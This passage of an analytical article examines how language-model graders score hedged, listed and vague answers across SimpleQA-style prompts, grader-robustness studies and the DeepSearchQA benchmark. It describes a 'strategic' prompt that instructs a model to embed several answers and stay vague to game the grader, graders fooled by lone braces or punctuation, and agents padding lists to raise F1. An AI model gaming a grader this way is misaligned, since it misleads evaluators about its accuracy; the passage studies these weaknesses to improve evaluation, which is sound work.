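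The revision doesn't settle how to grade a list with neither "and" nor "or", such as "1812, 1811". "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" remains in the incorrect section, so "1812 and 1811" should be incorrect, while "1812 or 1811" is not attempted. A grader could read "1812, 1811" as a claim that both years are right or as two guesses, and the new rule for uncommitted lists covers only "hedged statements". Whether the grade is incorrect or not attempted affects the F-score, and token F1 also scores this version of the list higher than the other two.

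The reasons given for "not attempted" contain a smaller inconsistency. The first is still that the answer lacks the important information in the reference, but the example that Haas and colleagues moved to this category includes both Malia and Sasha. They added a separate reason for lists that don't commit to an answer, and a grader has to give that reason priority to reach the intended grade.

Another new sentence limits the grade to the direct answer, so extra information doesn't matter, even if it is false, unless it contradicts the reference. If the reference is "1812", the answer "1812, when Thomas Jefferson was president" would be graded correct, although the president was Madison. *FreshLLMs* would give it credit in relaxed mode, which allows false extra information, but not in strict mode, where everything in the answer has to be accurate.

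For numerical questions, Haas and colleagues now set the required precision in the reference answer instead of the prompt. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is now 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is acceptable. Of the numerical references they classified, 44% require an exact match, 42% allow a margin of about 1% and 6% allow about 5%. The remaining 8% were identifiers or errors. Like Cambridge International's NOT and IGNORE, this lets someone decide in advance what graders should tolerate in answers to each question.

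The acceptable range applies to the reference and doesn't allow a model to answer with a range. Under the prompt, "around 100k" still counts as not attempted, and "between 1800 and 1820" is the same kind of answer.

### Prompts with looser or shorter rules

Not everyone has adopted the commitment rule. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (July 2026) still uses the 2024 sentence on hedging and the "120k" example.

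*Cortex* (October 2026) keeps SimpleQA's three grades but cuts the instructions to about 80 words and gives no examples. A correct answer gives the same information as the reference and adds nothing contradictory. An incorrect answer is "wrong, incomplete, contradictory, or adds a false claim". An answer is graded as not attempted if it is an admission of ignorance, a refusal, or too vague to make a factual claim.

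Without examples, several hedged answers don't clearly fit any one definition. "1812 or 1811" might be contradictory, but it offers each year only as a possibility, and the paper's description of the prompt puts "uncertainty" under "not attempted". "Between 1800 and 1820" is vague, but it makes a factual claim and could also count as incomplete. Even where the new wording is clear, the grades can differ from those of the original prompt. Wei and colleagues used the response that names Malia and admits to not knowing her sister's name as an example of "not attempted". Under *Cortex* it is incomplete, and so arguably incorrect. The Jefferson answer is also incorrect, because it adds a false claim.

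The *Cortex* grader receives only a candidate answer extracted from the response. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, also works from one extracted final answer. Extraction suits long responses that reason toward a conclusion, but it leaves part of the grading decision to the extractor. If the extractor passes on "1812 or 1811" whole, the judge still has to grade a list. If it passes on only one year, it has made the choice that the model avoided, and the judge can't tell that the response gave two. An extractor with access to the reference might pick the year that matches, which would amount to containment match.

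*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used the most lenient instructions, which were written to grade wordy, friendly responses. The judge received a correct answer and an incorrect one from the dataset. It had to return "correct" if any part of the response agreed with the correct answer. It could return "incorrect" only if the response explicitly agreed with the incorrect answer or directly contradicted the correct one.

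If the stored incorrect answer is 1865, "1812 or 1811" is correct under this rule. If the stored incorrect answer is 1811, the conditions for both grades seem to apply. "Between 1800 and 1820" contradicts nothing and doesn't match 1865, so the judge has no grounds for "incorrect" but has only two grades to choose from. The same is true of "I don't know". These instructions work only for responses that commit to an answer, even if friendly remarks surround it.

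Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models, offers a similar option. *Model Grading*, documentation from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two built-in graders. One assesses answers against a criterion, and the other judges whether the response includes a particular fact. Under an earlier template, the second grader judged whether the submission contained the content of an expert's answer. That template allowed two grades and instructed the grader to ignore style, grammar and punctuation, but it didn't mention rival answers.

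That amounts to containment match done by a language model. A grader that looks for the year will accept "1812 or 1811", but one that takes "content" to mean the claim that Citibank was founded in 1812 could reject it, because the response doesn't make that claim.

UK AISI has since added protections against responses that try to steer the grader. The current templates mark each part of the prompt with a random code, so a response can't convincingly fake the end of its own section, and the software reads only the last grade in the grader's output. These measures stop a response from posing as instructions, but they have no effect on a list of candidate answers, because the list is an ordinary answer.

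Users can supply their own instructions, including a commitment rule, or turn on partial credit, which is meant for answers that come close and is worth 0.5 by default. If a grader gave half credit to every two-year list containing the right year, "1812 or 1811" would have an expected score of 0.35, less than the 0.40 for "1812". But a grader might also give half credit to a plain "1811" when the right answer is 1812, because it comes close.

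### Five answers under seven sets of instructions

The table applies each set of instructions to the Citibank question, with "1812" as the reference. A question mark means the wording suggests a grade but allows another. The row for *FreshLLMs* uses its relaxed mode, the row for the study of warm models assumes that the stored incorrect answer is 1865, and the last row uses the earlier Inspect template.

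| Instructions | "1812" | "probably 1812, not sure" | "1812 or 1811" | "1811 or 1812, most likely 1812" | "between 1800 and 1820" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FreshLLMs* | credit | no credit? | no credit | no credit? | no credit |
| Wei and colleagues | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect? | not attempted |
| Pham and colleagues | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect? | not attempted |
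| Haas and colleagues | correct | correct | not attempted | correct | not attempted |
| *Cortex* | correct | correct? | incorrect? | correct? | not attempted? |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct? |
| UK AISI, fact inclusion | correct | correct | correct? | correct | incorrect |

How *Cortex* grades hedged or multiple answers depends largely on its extractor. If the extractor reduces "probably 1812, not sure" or "1811 or 1812, most likely 1812" to "1812", the judge receives neither the hedge nor the alternative date.

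The differences are large enough to change which answer is best for an unsure model. If the grader follows the instructions in the first four rows, no answer in the table has a higher expected accuracy than "1812" alone, at 0.4. Under a literal reading of the fact-inclusion template, "1812 or 1811" has an expected score of 0.7. Under the instructions from the study of warm models, "between 1800 and 1820" could score at least 0.9, because it covers the model's three leading candidates and the instructions give no reason to reject it.

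## Do language-model graders give credit to hedged answers?

A language-model grader may not follow its instructions, even when they are clear. For the imagined model in the Citibank example, listing two years scores higher on average than naming only the most likely one if the grader accepts more than 57% of the lists that contain the right year. For a vague answer covering the three most likely years, the threshold is 44%. Researchers have rarely measured these acceptance rates. They have more often measured how changes in wording affect the grade, or which kinds of wrong answers graders miss.

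### Telling a model to game the grader

Khatore and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took questions from two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, removed the answer options, and filtered out questions that make no sense without them, such as those containing "which of the following". That left 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions. Those two models and the smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B then graded the answers against the references.

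Each model answered under four prompts. The plain prompt specified a concise answer of three or four sentences, and the verbose prompt specified ten to fifteen. The "forward" prompt produced the contradictory answers described earlier. The "strategic" prompt contained instructions to consider embedding several answers if unsure and to stay vague enough to game the grader, along with a note that the answer didn't need to be accurate.

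The graders had short instructions to be strict, compare the response with the reference, and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. A second version allowed any score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Neither version mentioned lists, vagueness or contradictions.

Khatore and colleagues report that plain answers scored higher on average than manipulated ones in every experiment except those with Gemma-2-2B as the grader on GPQA. They conclude that this kind of grading is generally robust to low-effort manipulation. The table shows their GPQA results for the strategic prompt, as ranges across the four graders. "Raised" is the share of questions on which the strategic answer scored higher than the plain one. "Shift" is the change in the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

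| Answering model and questions | Raised, 0-or-1 grading | Shift, 0-or-1 grading | Raised, 0-to-1 scale | Shift, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, conceptual | 2.8–9.4% | −0.13 to +0.24 | 15–35% | −0.24 to −0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, quantitative | 0–6.5% | −0.66 to −0.34 | 13–33% | −0.79 to −0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conceptual | 2.8–7.5% | −0.24 to +0.30 | 24–48% | +0.06 to +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, quantitative | 1.1–7.6% | −0.21 to +0.13 | 28–49% | −0.13 to +0.11 |

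The "raised" columns count only gains. When Qwen2.5-7B graded GPT-4.1 mini's quantitative answers as right or wrong, the strategic prompt changed 6 of 92 "wrong" grades to "right", but the average fell by 0.66 standard deviations because many more answers went from "right" to "wrong". Percentages are higher on the 0-to-1 scale partly because a rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as a success.

The same measure can make a lenient grader look resistant. A manipulation can change a grade from wrong to right only if the grader marked the plain answer wrong, and Gemma-2-2B marked very few answers wrong. On some question sets, the average score it gave was a perfect 1.0. Its 0% for GPT-4.1 mini's quantitative answers is therefore weak evidence about whether it would accept a hedge.

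The claim that plain answers always won outside the Gemma results also doesn't fit the detailed figures. Twelve of the 32 shifts are positive, and eight of those come from the three graders other than Gemma. On the 0-to-1 scale, seven of the eight shifts for Qwen2.5-7B's answers are positive. The claim may refer to averages over both answering models, in which GPT-4.1 mini's large losses could outweigh Qwen2.5-7B's small gains.

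Most of those gains are not statistically significant. With about 100 questions in each set, a shift has to reach roughly 0.27 to 0.29 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, and only nine of the 32 do. Eight are losses on GPT-4.1 mini's quantitative answers, and the ninth is a gain of 0.30 from Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small gain or a small loss. The difference between the two answering models fits the arithmetic of listing candidate answers, since the weaker model has fewer right answers to lose by being vague.

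It is also unclear how many of the strategic answers were lists. Khatore and colleagues print only one example, about the light emitted by a lithium atom that has lost two electrons. The plain answer correctly gives the wavelengths as one-ninth of hydrogen's. The strategic answer is only that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", and it lists no alternatives. The model could evidently produce the exact factor, so leaving it out was a poor way to get credit from any grader.

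The forward prompt is a better test of whether graders accept rival answers. It gave the model the answer options, which the plain prompt did not, so the responses probably contained the right answer more often. They still scored lower on average, again except for Gemma-2-2B on GPQA. Graders with no instruction about contradictions apparently rejected many responses that presented two incompatible answers as equally valid.

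Khatore and colleagues don't report how often a grader accepted a response that contained both the reference answer and a rival, which determines whether listing answers raises a score. They also used the same fixed prompts for every question, and suggest that later work should search for wording that persuades a particular grader. Agreement among their four graders is weaker evidence than it might seem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that nine leading models used as graders make such similar mistakes that they amount to about two independent votes.

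### Extra names and missing details

A study of quiz answers found that language-model graders were much better at catching extra names than missing details. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested eleven language models as graders on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They then labeled the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model and counted how many of each kind the two strongest graders had marked wrong.

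| Kind of wrong answer | Marked wrong by GPT-4 Turbo | Marked wrong by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong person or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Names too many | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Names too few | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | 33.9% | 23.3% |

If graders accepted only one in ten lists that contained the right year, "1812 or 1811" would have an expected score of 0.07, far below the 0.4 for "1812". But the figure for extra names is based on at most 24 answers, or 2.7% of the sample. The example that Thakur and colleagues give also differs from "1812 or 1811" because it makes a false claim, as "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" does. The question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and the wrong answer names all five and adds James I.

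GPT-4 Turbo accepted 66% of under-specified answers, and Llama-3 70B accepted 77%. If they accepted "the early nineteenth century" as readily, it would have an expected score of at least 0.59. However, the example of an under-specified answer, "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers, is much closer to its reference, and many quizmasters would allow it. The result suggests that vagueness is a more promising way to get undeserved credit than listing, but it doesn't show how vague an answer can be before a grader rejects it.

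A grader's overall error rate doesn't show which kinds of wrong answer it accepts. Thakur and colleagues model each grader as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guessing, with a bias toward "correct". They estimate that GPT-4 Turbo gives the right verdict with probability 0.87 and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability 0.69. Under this model, it would accept 0.13 × 0.69, or about 9%, of wrong answers. It actually accepted under 2% of answers that named the wrong thing and 66% of under-specified ones.

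Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, from 45 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no guidelines to 301 tokens with guidelines and examples. The best graders, GPT-4 Turbo and the two largest Llama 3 models, agreed with human graders about equally well under all four, with a slight improvement as the detail increased. The weaker models agreed with people less when they had more instructions. A carefully worded rule about lists may therefore do little to improve a small grader, though none of these prompts tested such a rule separately.

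More recent graders still make mistakes on conflicting answers. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) used GPT-5.4-Mini to grade 8,295 answers from four benchmarks, most of them on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The model graded about 91% correctly. The researchers then added code to settle clear-cut cases before the model graded the rest. One group of rules, for invalid or conflicting outputs, decided 207 answers. GPT-5.4-Mini had graded 38 of those (18%) wrongly, about twice its overall error rate. No other group of rules corrected as many errors.

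Some of those 38 answers were malformed and didn't contain rival candidates, so the error rate for lists alone could be higher or lower. The code might not help with lists. Under their guidelines, the rules should abstain when a response contains conflicting final values, and the language model then decides the grade. It would probably decide the grade for an answer like "1812 or 1811".

### Accurate graders with specific weaknesses

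A grader can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept one kind of bad answer most of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven graders on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response. R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate on a standard test, but it accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of the problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate on the standard test and accepted the brace on 13% of the problems. Another grader, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems.

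In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, even when given the reference answer, so the weakness isn't confined to small specialized graders. These responses contain no candidate answers, so the rates can't be applied to lists. But they show why high average accuracy isn't evidence that a grader handles lists well.

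Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that language-model graders lean toward accepting wrong answers, although they cite one grader that rejected 39% of correct responses and accepted only 2% of incorrect ones. They also note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. A model in training keeps changing its responses and can drift toward whatever the grader accepts, so those rates may understate the problem.

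### Words of doubt

Some graders penalize expressions of doubt even when the answer is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to existing answers without changing their content. The 2,000 answers came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, responding to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a benchmark based on real web searches. People had already judged whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, human annotators checked the results, and five models with access to the reference answers graded every version as correct or incorrect.

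The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each grader accepted, first in their original wording and then with doubt added.

| Grader | Right answers, plain | Right answers, with doubt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
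| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Llama-3-8B rejected about half of the right answers once they expressed doubt, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. GPT-4-turbo hardly changed and, if anything, became slightly more lenient. The effect was smaller for New Bing's answers, where Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell by 26 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 7. Words of certainty had much less effect and didn't help. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of GPT-4's right answers when they sounded confident, slightly fewer than in the plain version.

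The wording hardly affected human graders' accuracy. In a separate test, groups of three people graded 100 answers in one of the three styles. They were 87.3% accurate for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% accurate for doubtful ones.

If these rates applied to the Citibank question, GPT-4o would give "1812" an expected score of 0.4 × 0.927 + 0.6 × 0.179, or about 0.48. Adding "I'm not sure" would lower that score to 0.36. With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, the same addition would raise the expected score from 0.40 to 0.42. Training against GPT-4o would therefore give a model a reason to sound more certain than it was, while training against GPT-4-turbo would give it almost no reason to change how certain it sounded.

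Part of the penalty may come from phrases that resemble a refusal. One of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a grader with only two options might treat a response that begins this way as a failure to answer. Wei and colleagues' grading instructions for SimpleQA explicitly allow hedged right answers, so the results above may overstate the penalty under that prompt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tried several prompting methods, some of which reduced the effect without removing it. All five graders date from 2024 or earlier.

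Telling a grader to ignore expressions of doubt can make it more lenient toward lists. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the grader to disregard "linguistic cues" and to mark an answer correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference. If the reference is 1812, this lets "probably 1812, not sure" count as correct. But "1812 or 1811" and "the early nineteenth century" arguably cover 1812 too, and the grader may be disregarding the very words that show a response doesn't give a single answer.

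A grader can agree closely with people and still give credit to hedged answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, two of the researchers graded 235 responses and found strong agreement with GPT-4o. They used the same lenient criteria, which would give credit to "1812 or 1811", so the comparison tests whether GPT-4o applied the criteria, not whether the criteria are good.

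### Responses that graders can't agree on

Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in the original SimpleQA instructions without deciding in advance what they would be. They ran the ten rounds of grading described earlier at a temperature of 2.0, which makes a grader's less likely verdicts much more common. They found four recurring kinds of response.

Two of them led to disagreement about whether the answer was correct. One was a right answer with added information, such as the response about the governor of Assam. The other was a number close to the reference. For example, a model was asked how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. It answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, when the reference was 200.

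The other two led to disagreement about whether the model had attempted the question. Some responses claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. For example, when asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, a model said it couldn't find him in the main soccer databases and suggested that his name might be slightly different. The rest were soft refusals and hedges, like the vague response about *Severance*.

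The *Severance* response is the closest of the four examples to a catch-all answer. Its grade was unstable because of disagreement about whether it counted as an attempt. Neither "incorrect" nor "not attempted" earns credit, though the choice between them affects the F-score, so the instability is at most weak evidence that a similar answer might sometimes earn credit.

None of the four examples is a list of competing answers, although Haas and colleagues later wrote a rule for such lists. The graders may have treated lists consistently, or the models may have produced too few for a pattern to appear. Consistent grades could still be wrong, since a grader that accepted "1812 or 1811" all ten times would show no disagreement. The test identifies kinds of response that need clearer instructions, but it doesn't measure how often a grader makes mistakes at an ordinary temperature.

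Unstable grades can also hurt models that answer correctly. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined graders that could return "cannot judge" and found that 79–89% of the answers receiving that verdict were correct. Part of that is to be expected if most of the answers in the sample were correct. Even so, scoring "cannot judge" as zero would mostly penalize correct answers. The paper instead proposes a score between 0 and 1, with similar scores for verdicts that graders easily confuse. Its grader also checks answers that match the reference for serious errors, and if it finds one, it cuts the main part of the score to a quarter. Under that system, "1812, though possibly 1811" would lose marks only if the grader counted an unsure second guess as an error.

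## How are extra answers scored when a question has several correct ones?

A question that asks for the planets in the Solar System has eight correct answers, and a good response names them all, so graders can't apply the commitment rule or treat a list as a sign of doubt. Only wrong items added to the right ones can count as hedging, and a score based on recall alone, like containment match, wouldn't penalize them.

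*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark made up largely of questions with several correct answers. Google released the benchmark in December 2025, a month before the paper. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields for agents that search the web. One prompt asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent has to collect candidates, check each one against every condition and decide when the list is complete.

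Some DeepSearchQA prompts have only one correct answer. In the setup described in EvalScope's *DeepSearchQA*, a guide to running the benchmark with the EvalScope testing software, the model does not see the question's type, so it has to infer from the wording whether to give one answer or several.

### Precision and recall over sets

Let S be the set of distinct answers in the response and G the set of reference answers. Precision is the fraction of the submitted answers that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the reference answers that the response includes:

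$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S|+|G|}$$

The benchmark's main score is the average F1 over all questions. It is calculated like token F1, but counts answers instead of words, so the word "or" doesn't lower the score and a long name has the same weight as a short one. If the reference answers are Belgium and France and the response lists Belgium, France and Italy, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

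Gupta and colleagues also put each response into one of four classes:

- **Fully correct:** the response gives every reference answer and nothing else.
- **Fully incorrect:** it gives none of the reference answers.
- **Partially correct:** it gives some of the reference answers but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** it gives every reference answer and at least one wrong one.

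They call the last class the hedging failure. One of their examples is a response that includes Pluto among the planets. Another answers "New Hampshire and Vermont" when asked which US states border Maine, although only New Hampshire does. The class also covers responses to questions with a single answer, such as "Brazil and Italy" for the winner of the 1994 World Cup and "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

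The class excludes many wrong extra answers. For example, a response that finds nine of ten correct items and adds five wrong ones is only partially correct, so its wrong items don't count toward the hedging figure.

It is less clear how single-answer questions are scored. Gupta and colleagues treat any extra candidate as a failure and describe F1 on these questions as always 1 or 0, but their formula gives "Brazil and Italy" 0.67. A scoring program therefore needs a separate rule for single answers. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* describes an implementation based on the benchmark's official starter code and gives the general formulas without mentioning such a rule. A program that applied those formulas to the Citibank question would give "1812 or 1811" an expected score of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for "1812".

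### What the grader reports

The grader is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It is prompted to produce two lists. The first contains the reference answers, each marked true or false depending on whether the response includes it. The second, headed "Excessive Answers", contains any answers in the response that aren't in the reference. A program then calculates the scores.

With this division, the grader doesn't have to decide how serious an extra answer is. Developers can decide that afterward, and they have chosen different rules. Sorokin's *kgmon/deepsearchqa* (2026), which packages the benchmark for Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, uses each question's F1 as the main reward. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that gives developers access to many models, scores a response 1 if it includes every reference answer and nothing extra,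 and 0 otherwise.

NVIDIA reports F1 and also has a point scale. A complete list with no extras earns 100 points, a complete list with extras earns 75, and a partial list earns up to 50, in proportion to the number of correct items. The first wrong item added to a complete list lowers the score by 25 points, and further wrong items don't lower it any more. If the correct answer is a list of ten US states, naming all fifty would earn 75 points, while naming nine of the ten would earn 45.

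The grader's prompt has no rule for answers that a response marks as uncertain. If a response lists the eight planets and adds "possibly Pluto", the grader could count Pluto as excessive, as if the response had stated it as fact. If the response mentions Pluto only to explain why it isn't on the list, the grader should ignore it, but the prompt has no example of this. An agent that explains its borderline decisions may therefore be more likely to lose points than one that gives only a list.

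### How often do systems add wrong answers?

Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, tested ten systems for Gupta and colleagues. Gemini Deep Research Agent gave all the correct answers plus at least one wrong one in 10.3% of its responses. GPT-5 Pro did so in 8.1%, o3 Deep Research in 11.7%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the weakest system tested, in 1.9%. This could mean that more capable systems hedge more.

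However, a response can be in this class only if it includes every correct answer. Gemini Deep Research Agent included them all in 76% of its responses and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 15%, so Haiku had far fewer chances to add a wrong item to a complete list. The last column of the table corrects for this by showing the share of complete lists that have extras.

| System | Complete lists, with or without extras | Complete lists with extras | Share of complete lists that had extras |
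|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 76.4% | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 73.3% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.5% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 56.0% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 48.2% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8% | 5.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28.2% | 4.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.9% | 2.9% | 15.3% |
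| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14.7% | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Across the ten systems, the fully correct rate has a correlation of 0.79 with the rate of extraneous answers, but −0.34 with the corrected share. In a sample of ten, −0.34 is too weak to distinguish from no link, so most of the apparent link with ability disappears after the correction.

Haiku's corrected figure of 12.9% comes from about 17 of 132 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 20%. The weaker systems also probably completed mostly the easier lists, where they may have been less likely to add a wrong item. Comparing systems only on questions that all of them completed would be fairer. Still, the gap between o3 Deep Research and GPT-5 is too large to be chance, and both come from OpenAI, so something other than general ability or the developer affects how often a system adds wrong items.

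Newer systems add fewer extra answers. In June 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown for three of its models in the Claude Mythos 5 system card, a report on that model's abilities and risks.

| Model | F1 | Fully correct | Fully incorrect | Correct with extraneous answers | Share of complete lists that had extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | 87.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
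| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | 86.9% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 84.8% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

The share of complete lists with extras was about 4–5%, compared with 10–21% for the systems in the January paper. The best-scoring systems now have the lowest shares, which is further evidence against the idea that more capable systems hedge more. Some of the improvement may come from the test conditions, since Anthropic ran its models at maximum reasoning effort, with web search and page-opening tools and a budget of a million tokens. The fully incorrect rate fell from 51% for Claude 4.5 Opus in January to 4% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June, a change large enough to suggest that the setups differed as well as the models.

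Anthropic has since published less detail about DeepSearchQA. Its July card for Claude Opus 5 gives only average F1, plotted against cost. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't list DeepSearchQA among its search benchmarks.

OpenRouter has more recent results under its all-or-nothing rule. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in its November snapshot, with 574 of 745 responses correct (77.0%). This score isn't comparable with Anthropic's figures because the models in OpenRouter's tests could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages. OpenRouter labels the other 171 responses "incomplete", but complete lists with extra items also fail under its rule, so it's unclear from this figure how many responses added wrong items.

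### A list that guessing would improve

A published OpenRouter example shows how F1 can still reward guesses. The question asks which universities were in the 2021 QS world top 20, the US top 10 and the world top 10 for arts and humanities. The reference answers are Columbia, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The agent named only Harvard and Yale, with a stated confidence of 55%. It had never searched specifically for the US top 10.

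Suppose a different agent had found the US top 10 and submitted all ten names without checking the other conditions. All five reference answers must be in the US top 10, so this list would contain five right answers and five wrong ones. The table shows how each possible response scores under the three rules.

| Response | Right | Wrong | Set F1 | All-or-nothing | NVIDIA's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
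| Harvard and Yale | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 20 |
| The whole US top 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0 | 75 |
| The US top 10 without Columbia | 4 | 5 | 0.57 | 0 | 40 |
| The five reference answers | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The unchecked list scores higher on F1 than the short, accurate one because it gains more in recall than it loses in precision. WJEC examiners take off a mark for each surplus tick. Under that rule, the ten names would score 0 and the two names would score 2.

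An item is worth adding if its chance of being right exceeds half the F1 that the list would have without it. The same threshold applies to attempting a question under the SimpleQA F-score. Without the eight added names, F1 is 0.57, so the threshold is about 0.29. Three of the eight are right, a rate of 0.375, which is above the threshold. If only two had been right, F1 would have fallen to 0.53.

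The third row also shows why the hedging class misses some padding. Without Columbia, the response contains as many wrong names as the full top 10 does, but it counts as partially correct.

An F1 of 0.57 isn't unusual for an imperfect list. Gemini Deep Research Agent's average F1 was 81.9 out of 100, with 66.1 points coming from fully correct responses and none from fully incorrect ones. The remaining 24% of its responses therefore had an average F1 of about 0.66. Adding an item to a list with that score raises the expected score if the item has a better than one-in-three chance of being right.

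The incentive to add guesses is strongest when a response has no correct items, because its F1 is 0 and extra guesses can't lower it but might raise it. 71% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's responses had no correct items. When a list is nearly perfect, a guess needs close to a 50% chance of being correct to raise the expected F1. Gupta and colleagues are therefore right that F1 penalizes large numbers of poor guesses, but it doesn't penalize every guess that is more likely wrong than right.

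The all-or-nothing rule is stricter. If the doubtful items are independent, including only those that are more likely to be right than wrong gives the best chance of getting the list exactly right, however good the rest of the list is. But a list missing one item scores the same as a list with nothing right, and OpenRouter warns that this makes small differences between scores unreliable.

### Hedging or a filtering mistake?

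Gupta and colleagues write that agents "cast an overly wide net of low-confidence answers to artificially boost recall". Their data don't establish that motive, or even that strategy, because the study measured which items were wrong but not how confident the agents were in them.

They attribute "Canberra or Sydney" to an attempt to reduce the risk of error, which is hedging in the usual sense. But they attribute Pluto to "classification drift" and Vermont to an association between nearby places, and both of those are mistakes. An agent that names Vermont because it believes Vermont borders Maine isn't trying to reduce its risk of error.

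The one real case of over-inclusion that Gupta and colleagues describe also looks like a mistake. The question was which botanists with papers in a section of Oxford's Sherardian Library had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't correctly remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure to know when to stop, but the agent had already found the people it needed and then failed to filter them correctly.

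Extra items can have other causes. An agent may list the same thing twice under different names, which Gupta and colleagues say was common. The reference list can also be out of date or incomplete, so the grader may count a correct item as excessive. The researchers had reviewers check the reference answers independently, but acknowledge that changes to websites can make an answer outdated.

They also acknowledge that grading only the final list makes it hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess, or unsound reasoning from an unlucky one. They suggest that future versions record the agent's searches and the pages it visits. These records would show whether the agent checked a wrong item against every condition. If it checked but misread a table, the item was a mistake. If it found no evidence either way and included the item anyway, it was more likely hedging.

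Asking the agent how likely each item is to be correct, before it writes its final list, would directly test the "low-confidence" part of the claim. Hedges should get low probabilities and honest mistakes high ones. Repeated runs could also help tell them apart. Sampling Gemini Deep Research Agent eight times raised its fully correct rate from 67% to 86%, so its answers evidently vary. A wrong item that appears in every run probably reflects a fixed misunderstanding, while one that appears in only some runs more likely reflects doubt.

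The most informative test would be to change the scoring rule and tell the agent about it. If an agent adds items to raise its F1, it should add fewer when told that any wrong item means a score of zero. Items it includes because it failed to filter them out should mostly remain. Anthropic found something similar with Claude Opus 5 on a coding benchmark. At its highest effort settings, the model lost points by making more changes than the task required, and a short instruction to stay within the task's scope recovered performance on most of those tasks. The model could therefore leave out the extra changes, but this doesn't show that it had made them to raise its score, since they lowered it.

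## Do models trained on string-matching rewards learn to pad their answers?

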